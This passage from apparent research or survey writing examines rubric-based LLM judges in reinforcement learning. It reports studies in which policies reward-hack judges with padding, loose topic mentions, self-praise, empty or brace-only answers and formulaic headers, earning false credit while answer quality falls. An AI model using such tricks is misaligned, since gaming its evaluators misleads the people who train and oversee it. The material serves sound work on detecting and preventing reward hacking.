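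A judge that passes this test in one domain may fail it in another. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gives nearly twice as much false credit in science as in medicine. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labeled verdicts about research reports and the work logs of coding agents. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.9 on the reports and 77.1 on the coding logs, which are about seven times as long. The best judges scored 94.7 on reports and 89.4 on coding logs, which is roughly as accurate as the human annotators were. Accuracy also varied with the type of criterion. On coding logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on criteria about planning but 72.1 on those about tool use.

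The test should run the judge exactly as training will. Peng and colleagues found that checking several criteria in one call saves time but lowers accuracy. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automated rubric generation, found that the wording of the judge's instructions affected how closely it agreed with experts.

A panel of language models can make the same mistakes as the judge, so some of the labels should come from people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, on responses from older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both domains. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so it also trailed GPT-OSS-120B when compared with experts, though by a smaller margin than when compared with the panel.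 The two comparisons used different measures and responses, but some of GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the panel may reflect tendencies that strong language models share.

Judges can err toward strictness or leniency. In tests by Goel and colleagues, three leading models were stricter than experts overall, and agreed with them on 89% to 98% of the criteria that the experts marked as violated. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, GPT-6.1 Sol was more likely to pass a criterion that annotators failed than to fail one that they passed. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that they failed (16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed (8%). The second count is higher only because annotators passed far more criteria than they failed. Because the sample had only 76 failed criteria, the true rate of wrongly passing them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 26%, so a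 developer should include plenty of failures in the sample.

The main weakness of this test is that it uses responses from before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine, one judge passed and a second judge failed 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training and about 45% after. A developer reusing a scorer can partly avoid this problem by testing it on responses saved from earlier runs. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled 100 responses from steps 20 to 200 of training and labeled 664 criteria by hand. Its judge, GPT-OSS-20B, matched 89.3% of those labels.

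### Editing answers and watching the reward

Even an accurate judge may be applying a rubric that rewards the wrong things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested for this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, one kind of change at a time, and recording how the reward changed. The edits imitated things that trained policies do, and the reward was a weighted sum of separate verdicts.

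| Edit | Average change in reward (points out of 100) | What a sound scorer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | Change little |
| Satisfy a criterion only in part | +2.2 | Change little |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | Stay the same |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | Fall clearly |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | Stay the same |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | Fall sharply |

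The paraphrase is the control because it keeps the meaning and changes only the wording, which alone can move the score by about one point. Naming an item raises the score far more, with an interval of 5.9 to 8.7 points. Including the needless test or omitting the advice changes the score no more than the paraphrase does, so the reward gives the policy almost no incentive to avoid either.

The medical rubrics had around 30 criteria, so each would be worth about 3.3 points if all counted equally. Naming an item therefore earned about as much as meeting two more criteria. If the effects add up, an answer that names an item but omits the key advice gains 6.4 points. In a GRPO group of eight whose rewards have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would raise the response's advantage by a little under 0.6. Naming an item is much easier for the policy than working out the right advice, so the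 policy will probably learn to name items sooner. The edits show only which changes raise the reward, and how fast a policy responds depends on what it already tends to write.

Developers can tell from individual verdicts, but not from an average, whether the training judge or the rubric is at fault. If an answer fails a criterion until it names a drug, the developer can give the revised answer and the criterion to the reference judge. If the reference judge fails the answer, the training judge is at fault. If it passes the answer, the criterion is too easy to meet.

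The results differ between domains, even with the same formula. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in general dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science, where 195 of the 300 edits left the reward unchanged. A science criterion might require deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law, which a policy can't do just by mentioning the term.

A developer can also use edited answers to test a new criterion before adding it to the rubric. The same team tested one that required a response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The judge failed 54.0% of the original answers on this criterion. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, about the same as the 56.3% for paraphrases. This suggests that the criterion detects clutter but largely fails to detect missing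 advice.

Someone has to think of each edit, so a clean result covers only the tricks that person thought of. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. One model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion while doing the task badly, and describes the defect. The training judge scores the response. If it gets full marks, another model call checks whether the defect is real and serious. One such response correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, which the rubric allowed because it checked only the capital. Writing actual responses seems essential to improving the rubrics. Using rubrics revised without them, the judge picked the better of two answers 71.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrevised rubrics and 77.1% for the full method. But the same model wrote the attacks and confirmed the defects, so the search can miss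 any error that model doesn't recognize.

### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Because training favors the responses with the highest scores, the scorer has to rank the best answers correctly. Best-of-*n* sampling can test this without any training. For example, the developer can sample 64 responses to each prompt from the policy, take the highest-scoring of the first 4, of the first 16 and of all 64, and compare them using a rubric-free judge. If the choice from 64 has a higher reward than the choice from 16 but is no better, the scorer has stopped measuring quality in that range. Choosing from 64 shifts the output distribution by about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, and a long training run may shift it further. The test also misses scoring errors on responses that the starting policy never generates, though adding answers from stronger models can cover some of these.

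A scorer can also fail by giving every response in a group the same score, since GRPO then gets no training signal from that prompt. The share of such groups depends on how many verdicts go into the reward and how hard they are to pass. If a single yes-or-no verdict decides the reward and each of eight responses has an even chance of passing, all eight tie less than 1% of the time. With a 95% chance of passing, they tie 66% of the time. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical rubric into one verdict, 63% to 66% of groups tied.

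If tied responses met different criteria, as B and C did in the worked example, the developer has to change the weights or the formula. If they met the same criteria, the rubric needs finer ones. *RuACT* (2026), a method that splits overly easy criteria into more specific ones, keeps a new criterion only if some responses in the group pass it and others fail. A developer can apply the same rule to any rubric before training.

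Ties may become more common as the policy improves. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of medical question answering, the rate of exact ties rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the training data to 7.7% in the third, when 85% of the ties were at full reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) likewise explains that, in its own policy training, a fixed rubric stops distinguishing between responses that already meet it. A scorer that gives the untrained policy many perfect scores therefore provides little signal for improving it.

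A wide spread of scores may not be useful either, because some of it may be noise. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini judged the same criteria eight times, and its verdicts agreed 97.2% of the time. Even at that rate, two runs on 20 criteria would differ on at least one verdict 43% of the time if errors were independent. GRPO would treat that noise as a real difference between responses. Scoring a few hundred responses twice shows whether scores vary more between responses than between runs on the same response.

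### Empty, self-praising and padded answers

Some judges accept answers that have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked punctuation-only answers as correct up to 35% of the time. A specialized judge called General Verifier accepted a single space as the answer to 66.8% of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

More recent results vary widely between judges. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 471 mathematics problems with 14 kinds of worthless answer, including a lone opening brace, a bare claim to be correct and the words "Thought process:". One small judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted the brace on 63% of problems. Another, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 on more than 0.4% of problems, and the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only one of them.

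An accepted trick does no harm if the policy never tries it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a trick's exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

A trick's exposure is *N* × *p̂* × FPR, where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p̂* is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the trick, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts those responses. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A trick that appears in 0.5% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge rejects it at a higher rate.

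The prediction held up well when Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. That trick also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs. But exposure predicts only which trick the policy exploits first, and a more widely accepted trick sometimes became dominant later.

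All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts. If one response in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 each if six do. A trick therefore gets the largest advantage on prompts where honest attempts usually fail, so an audit should include them.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger from worthless answers, because Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks by fine-tuning the policy on them. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses used any of the 14 tricks, and policies without planted tricks didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. The judges also compared short answers with a known solution. With a rubric, a blank response would fail most criteria that ask for particular content.

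An empty response may still pass criteria about what to avoid. Under the four shared criteria from the ibuprofen example, it is certainly concise, and a judge that applies the criteria literally might also accept that it contains nothing misleading, so it could score 0.25 or 0.5. If honest attempts at a hard question often score less than that, the policy can earn more reward by saying nothing. The developer should record the empty response's score for each rubric and count how many real responses score below it.

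To test for self-praise, the developer can append a sentence claiming that the answer meets every requirement. This should change the reward no more than a paraphrase does. Padding requires more care because the added material can be true and relevant. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding correct material that no criterion had requested raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. The share of answers that a separate judge considered free of redundancy fell by 25 to 38 points. Padding is a more serious risk than a reply that is only a brace, because policies often write more than necessary and almost never reply with a brace.

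### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

A judge's accuracy on a public leaderboard gives some information about how useful it will be, and choosing a judge this way would be much easier. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark were a good guide to performance in best-of-*n* sampling, but it considers a good score necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. This difference makes sense because reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that the benchmark may not contain. For generated rubrics, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that those with the highest average accuracy on preference benchmarks also trained the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

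However, a judge's benchmark accuracy doesn't always predict how good a policy it will train. *R-Align* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, likewise found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. The policy wrote longer and longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but not with a 72-billion-parameter one.

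Accuracy can mislead because it counts all errors equally. Two judges might each rank 90% of pairs correctly but affect training differently. If one judge's mistakes are random, they mostly slow learning. If the other errs whenever the worse answer is longer, its mistakes all push the policy toward longer answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that give more weight to the errors most harmful to training. These measures usually correlated better with the trained model's performance than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

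Lyu and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy did not help predict which tricks a policy would exploit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy scored 0.379 as a predictor, while exposure scored 0.974. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it was built from (0.979 against 0.933), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts and exploited the older model in only one. This shows that a highly accurate judge can still have an easily exploited flaw, but a comparison of four judges is too small to show that accuracy is harmful.

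A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the results of best-of-*n* and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do. For a rubric-based scorer, the closest equivalent is a set of the policy's own responses with trusted verdicts on every criterion, which the developer already has after the first test.

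## When the policy exploits the judge's mistakes

As training changes what the policy writes, different mistakes by the judge affect the reward. Several teams have therefore had stronger reference judges regrade the training judge's responses at regular intervals during training, using the same rubric. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference score levels off or falls, the policy is probably earning reward from the training judge's mistakes.

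### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 scientific ones. Every prompt had its own rubric. In each field, one copy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with GPT-OSS-120B, the weak and strong judges from the agreement tests described earlier. All other settings were the same, including 16 responses per prompt, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, and five passes through the data. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the reference panel of three leading models from the same tests scored the policy's responses to 300 test prompts.

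An average score mixes real improvement with false credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the policy has only just begun to pass. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it at the current checkpoint but failed it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

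$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt.

For the earlier rubric with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose that at step 100 the training judge credits the policy's response with only the weight-2 criterion, and at step 125 it credits the new response with all four. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. If all three panel members reject the weight-4 criterion, two reject the weight-3 criterion, and none reject the weight-1 criterion, the exploitation rate is 4/8, or 50%. Using a majority vote instead would give 7/8, or 88%. The credit for the weight-2 criterion might also be false, but it doesn't count toward the rate because it isn't new.

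With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Some of this is judging error that would occur without training. By the earlier estimate, about 31% of the weak judge's credit and 15% of the strong judge's was false on the untrained policy's medical responses. The comparison is rough because that estimate covers all credit and uses the panel's majority vote. But the strong judge's 15% to 21% looks much like its normal error rate, and there is little sign that the policy was getting better at finding the judge's mistakes. The weak judge's normal error rate can't explain a rise to 65%.

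The exploitation rate can also rise because honest gains shrink while false credit stays the same. Suppose that between two early checkpoints the policy gains 60 points of weight honestly and 40 through false credit, for a rate of 40%. If it later gains only 20 points honestly and the same 40 falsely, the rate is 67%. Honest gains did slow in these runs. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's panel score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. But the training judge's score kept climbing after the panel's leveled off, so the total amount of false credit must have grown too.

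In science, the panel's score rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250 and was 0.353 at step 450. Both policies trained with the weak judge therefore finished with higher panel scores than they started with. Most of the improvement came in the first half of training, and the second half mainly added false credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a policy's size had little effect on how much it over-optimized preference-trained reward models. Even the 32-billion-parameter policy is small by current standards and belongs to an older model family, so these runs are weak evidence about the most capable models.

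Each configuration had only one training run, and a second run with different random choices might have given somewhat different curves. The reference panel is also made up of models. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because the rates leave out every criterion on which the panel disagrees. That is true only if the panel isn't too strict. Its three models agreed only imperfectly with experts in the comparison described earlier, so an expert would probably pass some criteria that all three reject. The difference between the weak and the strong judge is more trustworthy than the exact rates, since the same panel graded both.

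### From false credit to worse answers

False credit may only waste training time, or it may make the policy worse. To find out which, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the two medical policies every 50 steps on the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 grading the responses against the physicians' criteria.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
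|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 150 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

At step 50 the two policies had almost identical scores, so the weak judge was good enough for the earliest improvements. The policy trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost 19% of its gain by step 450. (The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, but its scores don't support that.) The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at step 350 and then hardly changed. By step 450, the strong judge had produced a gain about 60% larger. More of that difference came from improvement the weak judge never produced than from the later decline.

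Yang and colleagues saw a much steeper decline on scientific questions. As a baseline for their dropout experiments, they trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on the full rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies on benchmarks outside the training data. The medical policies responded to the 1,000 difficult conversations in HealthBench-Hard, and the scientific policies answered 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that each have their own rubric.

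The results are directly relevant to reuse because none of the benchmark criteria appeared in the training rubrics for any prompt. GPT-4o-mini still overrated the policy's answers under these new criteria, which suggests that the policy had learned more than how to satisfy particular training criteria. On HealthBench-Hard, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

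On ResearchQA, a policy of the same size peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. The smaller policies also declined on both benchmarks. The table compares each policy's best reference score with its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard: peak | HealthBench-Hard: late average | ResearchQA: peak | ResearchQA: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
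| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Over the same late steps, the training rewards averaged between 92.7% and 98.0%. A developer watching only the training reward would have thought all six runs were going very well.

When the two judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600, it passed 89.5% of the ResearchQA criteria for the 8-billion-parameter policy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 46.0%. Claude failed nearly half of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed (43.4% of all criteria), but the reverse happened for only 0.1% of all criteria. Random errors would have been more evenly split between the two directions.

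Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the reference judge can't explain the decline. A judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers the whole curve by 10 points without making it turn downward. They acknowledge that a judge could become stricter as the responses change, for example if it dislikes long or formulaic answers. But this probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because late in training the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every scientific response ran up to the length limit. People would probably have marked such answers down too, although the study had no human graders to confirm this.

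It isn't clear why the scientific decline was so much steeper than anything Mahmoud and colleagues found. GPT-4o-mini's higher rate of false credit in science is consistent with the difference between the two benchmarks, but the science policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the same judge lost almost nothing after its peak, according to their panel. The studies also used different policies, test questions, reference judges and learning rates. The length limit may have contributed too, since an answer that fills its space with headers may be cut off before the substance.

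The peaks in both studies came between steps 200 and 240 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and HealthBench or ResearchQA was the test. Mahmoud and colleagues used a learning rate about four times as high, so the same number of steps doesn't represent the same amount of training in both studies, and this range isn't a general stopping point.

### Which mistakes earn the credit

To see what the false credit was for, Mahmoud and colleagues also collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the training judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the judge's explanation and the panel's objections, and wrote one sentence on the requirement the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted the cases into three types. The table illustrates each type using the question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril.

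| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys | Mentions only blood pressure |
| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Tells the user to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen | Says that ibuprofen "may not be ideal" with lisinopril |
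| Matches the topic too loosely | 29.4% | Recommends acetaminophen as an alternative | Says that other kinds of pain relief exist |

In nearly all the compound-criterion cases, the criterion had two conditions and the response met only one. These two-condition cases made up 32.9% of the total. In another 16.6%, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification, such as why the user should avoid a drug. The judge already had instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part, so repeating them is unlikely to solve the problem.

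The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the three types of false credit had nearly the same shares for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these are general weaknesses of rubric grading, not of one model. The inference is plausible, but broad categories can make different sets of mistakes look alike. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel after writing the descriptions that the classification relied on.

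Loose matching may help explain why responses grew so long. If a judge gives credit for touching on a topic, a response that mentions more topics will usually score higher. By the end of training, the medical policy's responses had grown to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. The science policy's grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether loose matching caused the difference in length.

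A judge can even credit content that is absent from the response. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The response says that guidelines differ between regions, but it doesn't ask where the patient lives or give a schedule. The judge still marks the criterion as met.

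Fan and Yoon measured how much credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version left out everything needed to meet the criterion but kept the general statements around it. The other left out general statements and kept the required content. The training judges then graded the edited responses.

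| Judge | Credit kept after removing the required content | Credit kept after removing general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The second column is the control, because those edits shouldn't affect the verdict. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, removing the required content reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than the control edit did. The newer judge did better, with a difference of 25 points, but still gave credit in about seven of ten cases where the response no longer met the criterion.

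These figures look much worse than the earlier estimate that GPT-4o-mini wrongly passes about 15% of the medical criteria that a response fails. That estimate includes many criteria on subjects that the response never discusses, which are easy to reject. In the deletion test, the judge had already passed each criterion once, and the surrounding text was still there. Some of the responses may also have lacked the required content from the start, leaving GPT-5.5 with nothing to remove. The test shows that these judges often fail to notice when an answer that sounds relevant is missing the required content, but it doesn't measure how common vacuous credit is overall.

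Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these two judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell, and vacuous credit persisted throughout. But not every measure declined. In the paper's main comparison, GRPO with a fixed judge raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 4.24 to 7.15. Like Mahmoud and colleagues, Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once and used models as the reference judges.

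### Adding a known bias to the scorer

When two judges disagree, a researcher has to infer which of them is wrong and what misled it. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the error themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, starts with an ordinary rubric score and adds a bonus for a feature that has nothing to do with quality:

$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

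*R*_clean is the judge's rubric score. A second judge looks for the chosen feature and sets *b* to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The bonus size, α, is 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the biased reward, but the researchers record its two parts separately, so they know exactly how much comes from the bias.

A bonus of 0.5 can outweigh quality. In the GRPO example with rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, response D was the worst and had an advantage of −1.67. If only D contains the favored feature, its reward rises to 0.8 and its advantage to about +1.5, while the advantages of B and C drop from +0.33 to about −0.9.

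Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of four biases on two tasks, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a dataset of instructions with specific constraints), for eight settings in total. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The lexical bias favored particular words, such as "empower" in one task and a closing "feel free" in the other. The tone bias favored warm or reassuring closings, the self-praise bias favored claims that the answer was good, and the format bias favored a fixed three-part structure.

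Six of the eight settings produced reward hacking, in which the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward leveled off or fell. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks and might have learned to produce them more often with more training.

Hacking is taken to begin at the first step where the average gap between the biased and clean rewards exceeds a threshold and the feature is common among the highest-scoring responses. With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of all responses earn the bonus. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the reported onset is the step that came up most often across 12 threshold combinations. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, all the combinations gave a step between 91 and 95. For the format bias on VerInstruct,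 the steps ranged from 301 to 443, so that onset is much less certain.

The table lists the onset for each of the six settings and the score on a benchmark close to the training task. For the VerInstruct settings, that benchmark was IFBench, which tests instruction following, and for the HealthBench settings it was HealthBench itself.

| Training data | Added bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score with the bias | Benchmark score without it |
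|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Wang and colleagues explain the wide range of onsets with the odds ratio, which measures whether the feature tends to appear in good responses. They took the responses from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted a response as successful if its clean reward was above 0.5. If *p* is the share of successful responses with the feature and *q* is the share of unsuccessful ones, then

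$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. A value of 0.53 would result if, for example, 10% of unsuccessful responses and about 5.6% of successful ones praised themselves.

The three features that the policy exploited earliest have the three highest odds ratios, and the two it exploited latest have the lowest. The proposed explanation is that if good answers often contain a warm closing, training that reinforces good answers also preserves the closing, which can keep earning the bonus. If self-praise appears mostly in bad answers, training for quality discourages it, so the policy takes longer to exploit it.

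This account is sensible, but six settings is a small sample, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. A feature that appears in one response in a thousand can have the same odds ratio as one that appears in half. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure, which includes the feature's frequency, predicted which trick a policy would exploit first. Wang and colleagues also attribute the lack of hacking in two settings to rarity, so rarity may explain some of the late onsets too.

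Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. With the lexical bias on HealthBench, the share of responses using the shortcut passed 20% at step 93 and 60% at step 111. The format bias was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B seems to have had difficulty producing the format. When Wang and colleagues asked for each feature directly, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%. The size of the bonus had almost no effect on how quickly the format spread.

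Hacking did start earlier when the bonus was larger. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with α at 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5, and at step 70 with 1. Most errors in real judges are probably smaller than these bonuses. In the medical edits described earlier, naming a relevant item raised the reward by only about 0.07, although adding correct but unrequested material raised it by about 0.23. With a typical bias, reward hacking would therefore probably start later than it did in these experiments.

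The "clean" judge has no added bias, but Qwen3.5-27B still makes errors of its own. Two of the researchers regraded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark results are further evidence that the hacking did harm. All six policies trained with the added bias scored lower than policies trained on the same data without it. On VerInstruct, all three biased policies also scored below the untrained policy's 31.7. On HealthBench, only the self-praise policy scored below the untrained policy's 42.8.

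Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage on both datasets, with losses of 9.6 and 11.3 points. A bias can therefore be harmful even if no hacking is visible for a long time. The harm also doesn't show up on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers to general requests, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the policy trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits that the biased reward had taught.

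## When the policy meets the rubric but answers worse

A response can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be worse than the one it replaced. Suppose the policy's answer about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril grows from two sentences to two pages. It now meets all the criteria in a long rubric, but the warning not to take ibuprofen comes near the end. Unless some criterion covers length or emphasis, a judge that applies the rubric correctly will score this answer above a short one that opens with the warning, so a better judge wouldn't help.

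### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They paired its answers to 500 prompts with answers from the same model before training, and had the three models on their reference panel compare each pair once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. Both comparisons gave a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these (70%) the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained one without it. The panel took no part in training, so errors specific to the training judge can't explain the reversal.

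In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell less with the strong judge. In the medical runs, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. These figures differ slightly from the table's because they come from a separate comparison of all four runs. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its untrained version.

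The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. The rubric-free panel preferred the untrained policy on 407 (57%) of the 718 prompts with a clear winner, and overall quality fell by 0.24. The trained policy's HealthBench scores rose under the strong judge because it met more of the physicians' criteria, but the panel didn't consider its answers better as a whole.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found a larger reversal with the same starting policy and medical dataset but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Training raised the share of rubric weight that the policy satisfied from 22.6% to 35.7%. But when GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's to the untrained policy's only 3.1% of the time. The average answer grew from about 2,400 to 9,200 characters.

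### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics give too much weight to what a response should include and too little to what it should avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Over half of that was for specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises faster than red cell mass in pregnancy. Only 8.6% was for absence criteria, in which they included both checks that the content is correct and bans on undesirable content. The remaining 1.1% fit neither category.

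The imbalance arises because a rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer contains, but an answer can be wrong, vague or tedious in too many ways to list.

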